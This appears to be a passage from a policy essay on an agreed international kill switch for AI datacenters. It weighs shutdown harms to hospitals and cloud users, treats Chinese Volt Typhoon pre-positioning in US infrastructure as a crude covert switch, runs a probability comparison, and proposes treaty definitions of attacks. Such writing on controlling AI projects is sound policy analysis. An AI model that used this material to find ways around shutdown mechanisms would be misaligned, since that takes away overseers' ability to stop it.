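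Both events differ somewhat from a kill-switch shutdown. Amazon's Virginia datacenters run websites, databases and payment systems, whereas a campus used only for training has almost no outside users, so switching it off would mainly hurt its owner. But most AI computing goes to inference, and a hospital that uses an AI model to read scans would lose it if the datacenter running the model were shut down. Amazon's engineers were also working to restore service from the first minutes. After a shutdown order, a datacenter's engineers might have to wait until two governments settled their dispute.

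Hospitals could reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping manual procedures, and cloud companies could do so by moving essential services to other sites. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they expect the damage to be manageable. That makes the threat more believable, but it also makes a mistaken shutdown more likely. Better backups for hospitals should therefore come with a stricter standard of evidence for ordering a shutdown.

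### Volt Typhoon and secret access

A rival may already have a crude switch that nobody agreed to. In February 2024, US agencies warned about Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state hackers mentioned earlier, whose victims included American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was mainly preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, rather than spying. Hurel and Mott call this kind of preparation "pre-positioning" in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*. China denies involvement.

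Such access would make a poor kill switch for datacenters. Cutting the grid would leave a datacenter running on its generators while nearby homes lost power. The hackers could not be sure that their access would work, and American engineers might remove it at any time. In a crisis, a Chinese commander who learned that the engineers were close to finding it would have to use it quickly or lose it, and that pressure to act first would make the crisis less stable.

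Secret access can deter only if the other side learns of it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, made remarks that the Americans took as an indirect admission of the hacking and a warning about Taiwan. The United States has apparently sent similar messages. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Such hints may make a government more cautious, but they also give its engineers a reason to search for the hidden access.

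The more reliable an agreed switch is, the less a rival needs secret access as a second way to stop AI projects. Suppose China wants to be able to stop American projects, and its secret access would work half the time. If the agreed switch works 70% of the time and the two fail independently, keeping the secret access raises China's chance of stopping a project from 70% to 85%. If the agreed switch works 95% of the time, the secret access raises the chance only to 97.5%, a gain hardly worth the risk of discovery.

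An agreed kill switch would most likely exist alongside China's secret access to American ports, pipelines and water systems, at least at first. China would probably keep that access because those systems would matter in a war over Taiwan whether or not anyone is building superintelligence. A promise to remove the hackers would also be very hard to verify, because Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group, mostly uses administrative tools already on its victims' computers and leaves few traces.

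An agreement could make access to a kill switch less dangerous by defining which actions count as attacks. Hurel and Mott urge governments to decide which cyber operations cross a red line and when they amount to a threat or use of force. The agreement could say that a shutdown through the agreed switch, with the required evidence and approvals, is not an attack, while interference with the power grid is. If American datacenters stopped, the president could then quickly tell a treaty dispute from the start of a war, unless someone had stolen the keys to the switch.
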